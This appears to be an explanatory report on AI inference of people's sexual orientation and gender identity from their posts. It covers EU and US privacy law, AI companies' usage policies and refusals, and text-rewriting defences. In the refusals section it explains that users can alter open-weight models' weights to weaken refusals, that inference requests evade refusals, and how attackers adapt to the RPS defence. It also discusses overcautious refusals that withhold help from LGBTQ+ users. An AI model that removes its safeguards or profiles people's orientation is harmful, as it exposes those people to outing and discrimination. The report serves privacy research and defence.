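The hypothetical system with 90% recall and 90% specificity has a precision of about 8% if 1% of the population has the characteristic. A police force that searched phones at random would need about 100 searches to find one person with the characteristic, but only about 12 if it searched people the system had flagged. This is a large improvement for a force that doesn't mind searching the phones of 11 people without the characteristic for each person it finds.

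A guess can be useful for some purposes even if it is no better than chance. A blackmailer can use a wrong guess if the victim fears the accusation, as can a rival if an audience believes it. A government that wants to frighten people out of discussing LGBTQ+ subjects may succeed by arresting straight people too, because others learn that even a harmless post can get them into trouble.

The possibility of error offers some protection when a mistake would seriously harm the accuser. Before making a serious allegation about a named priest, The Pillar paid for outside checks of its data. A manager with 200 applicants has no similar reason to check a chatbot's guess, because wrongly rejecting a few good candidates does the company very little harm.

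### The argument that LLMs change little

None of the documented harm in these cases required an LLM. Police can search phones and set up fake profiles. Platforms have viewing histories, and brokers sell location data that can expose people who have never posted anything. Even for posts, searching for phrases such as "as a gay man" is easy and finds many of the clearest disclosures. An LLM would mostly add guesses based on weak cues, which are its least reliable.

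This argument is strong for a well-equipped organisation that already has a suspect. Once the police hold a man's unlocked phone, a guess based on his public posts adds almost nothing. The argument is weaker for people with little money or skill. The Denver group needed millions of dollars and the bishops' help to identify the owners of the phones. A jealous colleague can't do that, but can use an LLM to profile an account for well under a dollar.

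A phrase search also needs a separate pattern for each wording in each language, so it misses many disclosures that an LLM can recognize, such as a man's remark that he and his boyfriend have adopted a dog. Finding such scattered disclosures is the most credible advantage of an LLM.

Some of the cheaper methods may also become harder to use. Grindr says it stopped sharing location data with advertisers in early 2020, and Growlr, another gay dating app, says it did so in May 2022. However, Boorstein and Kelly quote an advertising executive who says the trade in precise location data is still common. Public posts are harder to restrict in this way, because nobody can recall copies that other people have already made.

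## When the law treats a guess as sensitive data

The law can't retrieve copies of public posts, but it can restrict what people do with them. European Union law protects an inferred sexual orientation in much the same way as a stated one, even if the inference is wrong. Its protection of gender identity is less certain. In the United States, protection depends on the state and on who makes the inference.

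### A partner's name as sensitive data

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 9 generally forbids processing special category data, which includes data "concerning a natural person's sex life or sexual orientation". Exceptions include explicit consent, information that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves, and some scientific research. Anyone relying on an exception also needs a general legal ground under Article 6, such as a task in the public interest.

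A spreadsheet entry that labels someone "gay" clearly concerns that person's orientation, whatever the label is based on. It is less clear whether Article 9 also covers the source material, such as a post that mentions a husband.

The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Case C-184/20 Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, the declarations included information about the interests of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner". They didn't mention orientation, but if a male director's partner is called Tomas, readers can deduce something about the orientation of both the director and Tomas, who holds no public office.

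In answer to the Lithuanian court, the Court of Justice held that Article 9 covers data even if readers would need "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction" to infer the sensitive information, in the words quoted by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The Court rejected a narrower reading based on the wording of Article 9, which covers data "revealing" someone's politics or religion but data "concerning" their orientation. "Concerning" might imply that a closer link is required, but the Court reasoned that this reading would protect some kinds of sensitive data less than others.

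The judgment doesn't settle how weak an inference can be and still make a post special category data. A partner's name is strong evidence of orientation, but a fondness for musicals is weak evidence at best. If any faint statistical connection were enough, almost everything people write would qualify. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), case C-21/23, the Court held that customers' orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data even though the medicines might be for someone else. An inference therefore need not be certain, but the Court has set no minimum probability.

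This uncertainty mainly affects people who hold raw posts. Once someone has used an LLM to turn the posts into a label, the label concerns the user's orientation, even if the evidence for it was poor.

### Wrong guesses and gender identity

In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), case C-252/21, the Court held that Article 9's prohibition applies even if the information revealed is incorrect, and even if the company wasn't trying to obtain sensitive information. Article 9 therefore protects Carl, the straight man from the earlier example whose manager believes a program that labels him gay. The GDPR also gives him a right to have inaccurate data corrected. If he doesn't want to discuss his love life with his employer, he can instead ask for the label to be deleted on the ground that the employer had no right to create it.

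Article 9 isn't limited to minority orientations, so the label "straight" is also data concerning someone's orientation. The program in the earlier example creates special category data about all million users whose accounts it sorts, not just the 156,000 it flags.

The GDPR doesn't apply to "purely personal or household" activity, so it may well not cover a colleague who pastes Ben's posts into a chatbot out of curiosity and tells nobody. It does cover a manager who does the same thing to decide on a promotion, and probably someone who publishes the answer.

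Article 9 doesn't mention gender identity. A record of hormone treatment is health data, but many trans people have had no treatment, and the word "trans" in a spreadsheet isn't a diagnosis. One could plausibly argue from the Lithuanian case that the word indirectly reveals something about health, but no Court of Justice judgment has clearly settled this. A combined "LGBTQ+" label is easier to classify as sensitive data because it at least partly concerns orientation. A separate "trans" label might therefore have weaker protection than the cruder combined one.

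Even where Article 9 doesn't apply, gender identity is still personal data, and people have rights over it. In *Deldits* (2025), case C-247/23, a trans man with refugee status in Hungary wanted the authorities to correct a register that listed him as female. The Court held that the GDPR's right to correction covers gender identity and that a state can't demand proof of surgery. So if a company's program labels Dana, the trans woman from the invented cases, as male, she has good grounds to demand a correction.

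### What people have "manifestly made public"

Someone who scrapes public posts will probably rely on the exception for information that people have made public themselves. The Court interprets this exception narrowly. In the 2023 Meta case, it held that the exception applies only if the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the information accessible to the general public. Chambers' *Data protection and targeted online advertising* notes that clicking "Like" or "share" isn't enough by itself. The Court's interpretation is much closer to Rumbold and Wilson's view of privacy than to Mainz's.

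The Court of Justice of the EU's *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024) concerns Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner who mentioned his sexual orientation at a panel discussion open to the public. He received Facebook adverts aimed at gay people although he hadn't stated his orientation on his profile. An analysis he commissioned found that it could be inferred from his friends list, much as the MIT students' program would have predicted.

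The Court accepted that he might have manifestly made his orientation public by his statement, and left the Austrian Supreme Court to decide whether he had, according to SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems*. Even if he had, the statement didn't allow Meta to process *other* data about his orientation, collected from outside websites and apps, to personalise adverts. The Court's point was that one public statement doesn't make everything else on the subject available, though Kroet (2024), in *Meta cannot use public data on sexual orientation for targeted ads*, describes the ruling as a ban on using data from public sources.

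The Court also held that a platform can't combine all the personal data it obtains for targeted advertising without any limit on time or type of data. Both rulings concern advertising, so applying them to other uses would extend them, but the reasoning seems to carry over. A man who writes "gay" in his public bio has probably made that fact public, but he hasn't agreed to let anyone run ten years of his comments through a model to infer whom he dates.

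### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, a leaked draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would have removed much of this protection by limiting special category data to information that "directly reveals" a sensitive characteristic. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that explicit statements such as "I am Muslim" would have remained covered, while patterns found through profiling would not. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research institute, gave the example of location data showing that someone was in a gay bar.

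The narrower definition would have made the law more predictable, since companies can recognise an explicit statement more easily than they can foresee what a model might infer. But it would have given people who had stated their orientation more protection than people who had kept it private. The digital rights network EDRi objected in *Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk* (2025) that "modern discrimination happens through inference".

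The Commission dropped the change from the version it published on 19 November 2025 (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). Anu Talus, who chaired the umbrella group of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The published proposal added an exception for processing sensitive data when developing and operating AI. According to a note by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, the exception is meant only for those who don't aim to process such data but end up with some anyway. An AI company whose training data happen to include posts by gay users could rely on it, but someone who asks a model which users are gay could not, because that person is trying to obtain sensitive data. *Unpacking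 the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* summarizes a February 2026 opinion in which the data protection authorities asked for the exception's scope to be clarified.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and includes provisions on using sensitive data to train AI models. The position doesn't appear to revive the "directly reveals" limit. Schrems's organisation noyb attacked the text in *AI* (2026), arguing that it would automatically give companies a "legitimate interest" in using personal data for AI. Even if noyb is right, a guess about orientation would still need an exception, because legitimate interest is a ground under Article 6 and doesn't lift Article 9's separate prohibition.

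None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must settle its own position before the final negotiations can begin, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, which noyb's *Ranking* (2026) sorts and grades. Talks in the Parliament have paused because its largest political group, the EPP, is divided, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. The existing Article 9 and the Court's broad interpretation of it still apply.

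### Why the AI Act's ban misses text

The EU's AI Act contains a ban that seems at first to cover all of this. Article 5(1)(g) prohibits biometric categorisation systems that sort individual people, based on their biometric data, in order to infer characteristics including their "sex life or sexual orientation". An LLM that guesses from posts meets some of the conditions but not all:

1. It is an AI system.
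2. The person using it sorts individual people into categories.
3. One of the categories is sexual orientation, which is on the Act's list.
4. The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images.
5. What someone writes about their weekend isn't data of that kind.
6. So the guess appears to fall outside the ban.

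The fifth step is the weakest. Typing rhythm is widely treated as biometric, so the category extends beyond physical traits, and writing style is arguably a behavioural characteristic. A lawyer could therefore argue that a system that analyses only style, such as sentence length and punctuation, uses biometric data. The argument is much weaker for a model that relies on the word "boyfriend" in a post, because it is using what the writer said.

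This rule could make it illegal to use a face classifier like Wang and Kosinski's in the EU, but it doesn't ban a chatbot from making the same guess from the same man's bio. It also doesn't cover programs that claim to recognise trans people by their faces, because gender identity isn't on its list of traits. Lawmakers can add prohibitions, and the European Parliament has approved a ban on "nudifier" apps (*AI Act*, 2026). Until they prohibit such guesses from text, the GDPR is the main obstacle to them.

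Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing users adverts based on profiling that uses special category data. Unlike Article 9 of the GDPR, it has no exception for consent. Since the Court counts inferred orientation as special category data, a platform can't avoid the rule by guessing which users are gay instead of asking them. But the rule covers only showing adverts, and it exempts most small companies. If a platform stores the guess or uses it to recommend videos, the GDPR applies instead.

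### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Many states have their own privacy laws, and some of those laws address inferences more explicitly than the GDPR does.

| State | What the law covers | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| California | Inferences used to build a profile of someone; sexual orientation is sensitive | Rights to see the data and limit some uses |
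| Colorado | "Sensitive data inferences", including about orientation | Consent, with a narrow exception |
| Oregon | Orientation and "status as transgender or nonbinary" | Consent |
| Maryland | The same two characteristics | Use only where strictly necessary for a service the person requested; no sale |
| Washington | Health data, including on gender-affirming care, even if inferred by machine learning | Consent, unless needed for a requested service; people can sue |

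Colorado's rules come closest to the Lithuanian judgment. Web browsing data become sensitive there if a company uses them to infer someone's sexual orientation. Unlike Article 9, the laws in Oregon and Maryland expressly protect trans and nonbinary people.

These laws leave large gaps for guesses from social media. They mostly cover companies above a certain size, so they don't apply to an individual such as a jealous colleague. They also generally exclude publicly available information, and a company could argue that this includes public posts. California's attorney general partly closed this gap in a 2022 opinion, which concluded that people have a right to see a company's inferences about them even if the company drew them from public information. But that right doesn't stop a company from making the guess, and people can use it only if they know which company to ask.

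The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies nationwide for unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, people can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. In a 2024 case against the data broker Gravy Analytics, the FTC applied this test to the sale of inferences about people's health, politics and religion that the company had drawn from their locations. The FTC could plausibly make the same argument against a company that sells lists of users who are probably gay. A case against a company that inferred orientation after promising not to would be easier to make, because breaking that promise is deceptive.

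The FTC's authority mostly doesn't extend to genuine nonprofits, so it would have had clearer power over the brokers who sold the dating app data in the Burrill case than over the Denver nonprofit that bought such data.

### When the state is the threat

Russia's Law on Personal Data also restricts the processing of information about people's "intimate life", health, politics and religion. Its wording resembles Article 9 and could cover a guess about orientation. But the law makes exceptions for state security, counter-terrorism and police investigations. Since Russia treats the LGBTI movement as an extremist organisation, police can present a search through someone's posts as an ordinary investigation.

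Roskomnadzor, the media regulator behind Oculus, also enforces the data protection law. A gay man whose employer has labelled him could complain to it, but he would draw the attention of an agency that searches for LGBTQ+ content.

EU police also operate outside the GDPR, under a separate directive that lets them process data on orientation only where strictly necessary. Independent regulators and courts can check whether it was. These limits work only if someone is willing and able to enforce them against the government. Where nobody is, people are safer if companies and researchers never create a list of people's orientation, because police can seize a list that was compiled lawfully for another purpose.

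### A university team labels 1,000 profiles

Suppose a team at a university in the EU wants to study how LGBTQ+ people discuss health care. It collects 1,000 public profiles, removes the usernames, and has a commercial LLM label each user 1 for LGBTQ+ or 0 for not, without asking any of them.

The GDPR still applies to the project after the usernames are removed, because anyone can identify the author of a distinctive post by pasting it into a search engine. Each of the 1,000 labels is also special category data, whether it is 1 or 0, correct or incorrect.

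The team therefore needs an exception. It hasn't obtained explicit consent, and the exception for public information would probably cover only some of the profiles:

| What the account contains | Has the user manifestly made their orientation or gender identity public? |
|---|---|
| "Gay" in the current public bio | Probably |
| "Bi" in an archived bio, since deleted | Doubtful, since the user has withdrawn it |
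| A post mentioning "my boyfriend" | Arguable, since the user may not have meant to announce anything |
| "Proud mum of a trans son" | Not for the son, who didn't write it |
| A rainbow flag | Probably not, since many allies use it |
| Posts about musicals and fashion | No |

The team can't sort the profiles into these rows without reading them, which already means processing the sensitive data of people in the lower rows. The team could reduce the problem by searching only for explicit self-descriptions in current bios, as the Twitter health studies partly did. That would be a different study, with fewer people and much better evidence about each one.

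Otherwise the team will have to rely on the research exception. The exception requires safeguards, processing that is necessary and proportionate, and a basis in EU or national law, so the outcome varies between countries. Germany's federal law, for example, allows such research without consent if the researchers' interests substantially outweigh those of the people studied. The Omnibus proposal also defined scientific research, but a Council draft dropped the definition, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The proposed AI exception wouldn't help, since the team is deliberately seeking sensitive data.

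Necessity could be the hardest part to show. If the research question is about patients' experiences, the team could survey volunteers instead. If the labels are only meant to help with another task, the team needs evidence that they do. AIWizards' labels produced no measurable gain in recognising reclaimed slurs. A study of how LGBTQ+ people talk when no researcher is questioning them has a stronger case, because a survey can't replace it.

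A team that uses a commercial LLM also needs a contract that limits what the AI company can do with the posts, and a lawful way to send them outside the EU if the company processes them there. The team should also assess the risks in advance and keep the labels no longer than necessary. The AI company's rules may forbid this use even if the law allows it.

The GDPR also normally requires the team to tell people that it has collected their data. Researchers are exempt if this would take disproportionate effort, but that is harder to argue for 1,000 account holders than for a million. But a message about a study of LGBTQ+ users could itself out someone whose partner or parent reads it. It would be safer to send a general notice to everyone whose profile the team collected, without revealing anyone's label.

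The AI Act's ban probably doesn't apply while the team uses only text. It could apply if the team also gave the model profile pictures and the model inferred orientation from faces. The Act's exemption for systems developed solely for research doesn't cover a commercial chatbot. The Digital Services Act's advertising rule doesn't apply because the team isn't a platform showing adverts.

An American university studying American users would face far fewer obstacles. California's law covers businesses, the FTC has little power over nonprofits, and the federal research rule that exempted the first two Twitter cohort studies might exempt this one too. The GDPR covers organisations abroad that monitor people's behaviour in the EU, so it might still apply if some of the 1,000 users were there, and a team that hadn't recorded where its users lived wouldn't know whether any were.

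## What refusals, text rewriting and research rules can prevent

AI companies' rules apply to customers in every country, so they can restrict people whom the law mostly does not, such as an American research team or the colleague who looks into Ben's orientation out of curiosity.

### What the companies forbid

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November comes closest to a complete ban. It forbids classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, and lists "inferring sensitive attributes" among its examples. It doesn't name sexual orientation or gender identity, but it would be hard to argue that they aren't sensitive.

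Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans sorting people by sexual orientation using biometric data. Like the EU AI Act's ban, which it closely resembles, it doesn't cover inferences from text. Other rules in the policy apply to text less directly, such as those against tracking someone's online activities without consent, compiling dossiers to harass people, and discriminating on the basis of sexual orientation. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* also forbids using agents to "create profiles based on individuals' protected attributes", which would probably cover a system like AutoProfiler if someone used it to look for gay users.

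SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers Grok, the chatbot from the company previously called xAI. It bans stalking, doxing (publishing someone's private details) and violating a person's privacy, but has no rule about inferring sensitive attributes. It also bans portraying someone "in a false light", which could cover false outing but not a correct guess.

Read literally, the three policies treat the same people quite differently:

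| Who asks for the guess | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague curious about Ben | Forbidden | Arguably forbidden, as tracking his online activity | Forbidden only if the guess violates his privacy, which philosophers dispute |
| A manager rejecting gay applicants | Forbidden | Forbidden as discrimination | Forbidden if the decision is automated or illegal |
| Police choosing whom to investigate | Forbidden without approval | Forbidden | No specific rule on police use |
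| A university team labelling 1,000 profiles | Forbidden without approval | Perhaps allowed, as anonymised analysis | No specific rule |

The bans for governments allow exceptions. OpenAI can grant them to particular partners, and Anthropic can adjust its restrictions in contracts with some governments if it considers the safeguards adequate. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, rules out their use for persecution or mass surveillance. This rule would clearly cover a police force searching for gay men, but not a colleague asking about one person.

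### When a model refuses

If a model refuses to infer someone's sexual orientation or gender identity, the customer who asked doesn't get an answer. A company can also monitor how customers use its models and suspend those who break its rules, but by then they may already have the answer.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, write that requests to infer personal characteristics look harmless and don't trigger refusals. They give no refusal rate, but GPT-4o correctly inferred 71% of the characteristics in a set of synthetic comments, so it can't have refused more than 29% of the time. The test covered the same eight characteristics as Staab's study, which don't include sexual orientation, and models may well be more cautious about that. Refusals also depend heavily on wording, as the experiment with names showed,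 so a refusal rate for orientation would mean little unless the test used several wordings and recorded whether each request concerned one person or many.

Refusals are most effective against people with little skill or determination, such as a jealous colleague who tries one chatbot and gives up. They are easier to get around with an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, which labelled users for AIWizards. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone with a suitable computer can download it and run it privately. The developer can't see the requests or suspend an account. The model may still refuse, but the user can alter the weights to make refusals less likely.

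A model that refuses too much also withholds useful help. GLAAD gives the example of someone who uses a chatbot to practise coming out, and suggests that parents could use one to find good information about supporting an LGBTQ child. A model that treated every mention of orientation as a privacy risk would help neither. GLAAD also cites a 2024 article in *Nature Computational Science* reporting that safety filters had disproportionately removed LGBTQ+ content. A crude rule against discussing orientation could easily have the same effect, though the article is evidence about filters rather than about chatbots refusing to guess. In a survey of LGBTQ adults in the US that GLAAD cites, 72% were concerned about AI and privacy, and 73% hoped AI would help LGBT people find accurate and inclusive information.

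A better rule would be for chatbots to decline to guess other people's identities but talk freely with users about their own. If Sam, the sixteen-year-old from the earlier example, asks a chatbot whether she is a lesbian, it can discuss her feelings without choosing a label for her. The rule is harder to apply when a man pastes in posts he says are his own and asks whether they reveal his sexual orientation. Checking is a sensible precaution, but the posts could be his neighbour's, and the chatbot has no way to verify whose they are. Refusing would protect the neighbour, but it would also leave a man asking about his own posts to guess what they reveal.

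### How anonymisation works

The same problem affects software that rewrites posts to hide personal characteristics, because it usually has to infer the characteristic first. One LLM simulates an attacker by guessing a characteristic, such as the author's occupation. Another rewrites the passages that led to the guess, and the first LLM tries again.

Yan and colleagues call their version of this method TRACE. It gives the rewriting model a list of the words that seem to matter most to the guess and a step-by-step explanation of the guess, with the evidence for each step. The researchers choose the words using the attention weights of a small Llama 2 model, which indicate how much that model draws on each word when it is about to answer. The rewriting stops when the attacker's confidence is low, the text no longer changes, or five rounds have passed.

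The rewriting model has instructions to make details more general but not to invent any. One example it receives changes "my husband and I" to "my partner and I". If the writer is a man, that edit would remove the clearest evidence of his orientation.

A second method, RPS, adds a string of text to the post without changing the original wording. A program makes random changes to the string and keeps those that make a particular model more likely to begin its answer with words such as "I cannot". The program needs the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, so the researchers tested RPS only on open-weight models. If RPS works, the model refuses even though no company is supervising its use.

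The table shows how often the attacker guessed correctly after GPT-4o rewrote the text. The earlier method is a similar guess-and-rewrite system from Staab's group.

| Attacker | Comments | No defence | Earlier method | TRACE | TRACE and RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Synthetic | 57% | 19% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Synthetic | 71% | 26% | 27% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Synthetic | 68% | 26% | 24% | Not tested |
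| Llama 3.1 8B | Reddit | 61% | 33% | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Reddit | 79% | 41% | 30% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reddit | 73% | 43% | 33% | Not tested |

Rewriting clearly helps, and it helps more than people's own edits, only 28% of which worked. GraphProfiler's results also suggest that changing what is posted helps, since deleting the posts it cited sharply reduced its accuracy. It is less clear that TRACE improves on the earlier method, because the two scored almost the same on the synthetic comments and the Reddit test was probably small (every percentage in it is a multiple of 1/70).

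RPS is also weaker than its 0% results suggest, because attackers can adapt to it. When Yan and colleagues tested it on its own against attackers who had done so, accuracy rose as high as 34% for Llama 3.1 and 27% for a Llama 2 model, more than half of what each achieved with no defence. Someone who goes to the trouble of running their own model may also adapt to the defence.

### What the rewriting costs

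An LLM judge rated the rewritten comments for meaning, readability and invented content. TRACE scored 87% with GPT-4o and 81% with GPT-3.5, compared with 88% and 92% for the earlier method. RPS scored 98% on a different measure, which compares a text's meaning before and after the change. That measure may not capture how odd a post looks when it ends in a string of partly random words.

One of the paper's examples shows the loss more clearly. A man remembers his teenage love of James Bond and writes that it took imagination to picture himself, "a bloke in Montreal", in Sean Connery's roles. In TRACE's version, he is "a person in a city" who liked some famous films, with no mention of Bond, Connery or the gadgets. The loss could be even greater in posts about being gay. If a man writes that a landlord turned him and his boyfriend away, a version that hides his orientation also hides what he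 is complaining about.

In the Bond example, the model guessed after the rewrite that the author was female, and this counted as a successful defence because the guess was wrong. A gay man who wants strangers to think he is straight would welcome a similar error about his orientation. But if a rewrite led a model to label a straight man gay, that would also count as a success, even though it falsely outed him. Yan and colleagues also tested a variant of RPS that steers the model towards a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. It reduced one model's accuracy from 58% to 10%. Such a tool could label Dana, the trans woman from the invented cases, as male, which is the label she would least want.

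TRACE reduced accuracy much more for some characteristics than for others. Against one of the Llama 2 models, it cut accuracy from 74% to 7% for location, from 57% to 29% for relationship status and from 79% to 53% for gender. With two options, 53% is close to chance if the test included about as many men as women, so the rewriting may have removed nearly all the useful evidence of gender. The researchers instead take the gender result as a sign that rewriting can't fully protect characteristics with few possible values.

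Accuracy would be an even worse measure for orientation, because always answering "straight" scores well. A proper test would check whether a model still guesses differently for gay, bisexual and straight users after their posts are rewritten. Yan and colleagues didn't test orientation, and their results for gender don't show whether TRACE can hide that someone is trans.

Rewriting a post removes the evidence, so unlike a refusal, it protects the author against any company's model and against open-weight ones. It doesn't affect copies that someone has already saved, a friend's photos, location data or a platform's record of the videos someone watched. Using a commercial chatbot to rewrite old posts may also create a new record, because the company receives the originals along with an explanation of what they reveal. According to a Stanford study that GLAAD cites, six leading AI companies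 use people's chats for training by default, and some store them indefinitely. Running an open-weight model on one's own computer avoids this because no company sees the posts, but the same privacy lets people who use such models to snoop on others go unnoticed.

### Does this ask LGBTQ+ people to hide?

A straight woman can mention her husband online without wondering what a program will infer from it. If the main defence against programs that guess sexual orientation is to rewrite posts, gay people have to do extra work and say less about their lives, while the people doing the guessing change nothing. Teenagers like Sam would also find fewer people like themselves online. Once rewriting tools are common, others may blame a man who is outed for not having used one.

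The objection is a good reason not to rely on rewriting as the main defence, but rewriting is still worth offering. Someone who is out to his friends but not to his parents already edits what he says, and a tool that shows him the clues he has missed gives him more control over who finds out. He may reasonably accept a duller post if it helps him avoid a confrontation with his family.

Yan and colleagues think the responsibility often falls on users because developers can't remove a model's ability to make inferences without making it less useful. They are probably right about that, but companies can still decide how their own products use this ability. GLAAD recommends that companies avoid inferring users' sexual orientation or gender identity, keep as little of this data as possible, and use it only if people have opted in. Users should also be able to see what a company has inferred about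 them, challenge mistakes and delete the data.

These recommendations would limit platforms and advertisers most, although it would be hard to verify that a recommendation system never infers sexual orientation or gender identity. They concern what companies infer about their own users, so they offer little protection to someone whose posts a stranger pastes into a chatbot.

### What researchers can do

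Researchers can prevent some harm by leaving out labels they don't need, as Visconti and Manzi did in the slur competition. If the research question is about LGBTQ+ people, volunteers can consent and supply the correct labels themselves, although error rates measured on them may not hold for people who are less open. GLAAD wants companies to test whether their products harm particular groups, which is difficult without knowing who belongs to those groups. Companies could also recruit volunteers, who can say which groups they belong to.

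Many studies also need only a total, and a total can be accurate even when the individual labels aren't. If researchers know a system's error rates, they can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The hypothetical system from the section on accuracy flagged 15.6% of accounts, with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. The formula gives (0.156 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.07, which is the correct share even though 60% of the flags were wrong. But this works only if the error rates are right. If the false positive rate were really 12%, the same flags would imply a share of only 4.6%. So even a study that never reports on individuals has to check a sample of guesses against people's own answers.

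Publishing only totals doesn't always hide individuals. If a paper reports that all three users it found in a small county are gay, anyone who can identify them learns their orientation. Researchers can avoid this by merging small groups and by deleting the individual labels after the analysis. They should be equally careful about sharing a trained classifier, since it can label people who were never in the study. The mock dataset that comes with *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* is a useful precedent because it lets others run the code without receiving any real user's bio or label.

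Review boards and journals can require academics to take these precautions, but they have no power over a manager, a parent or a group like the one in Denver.
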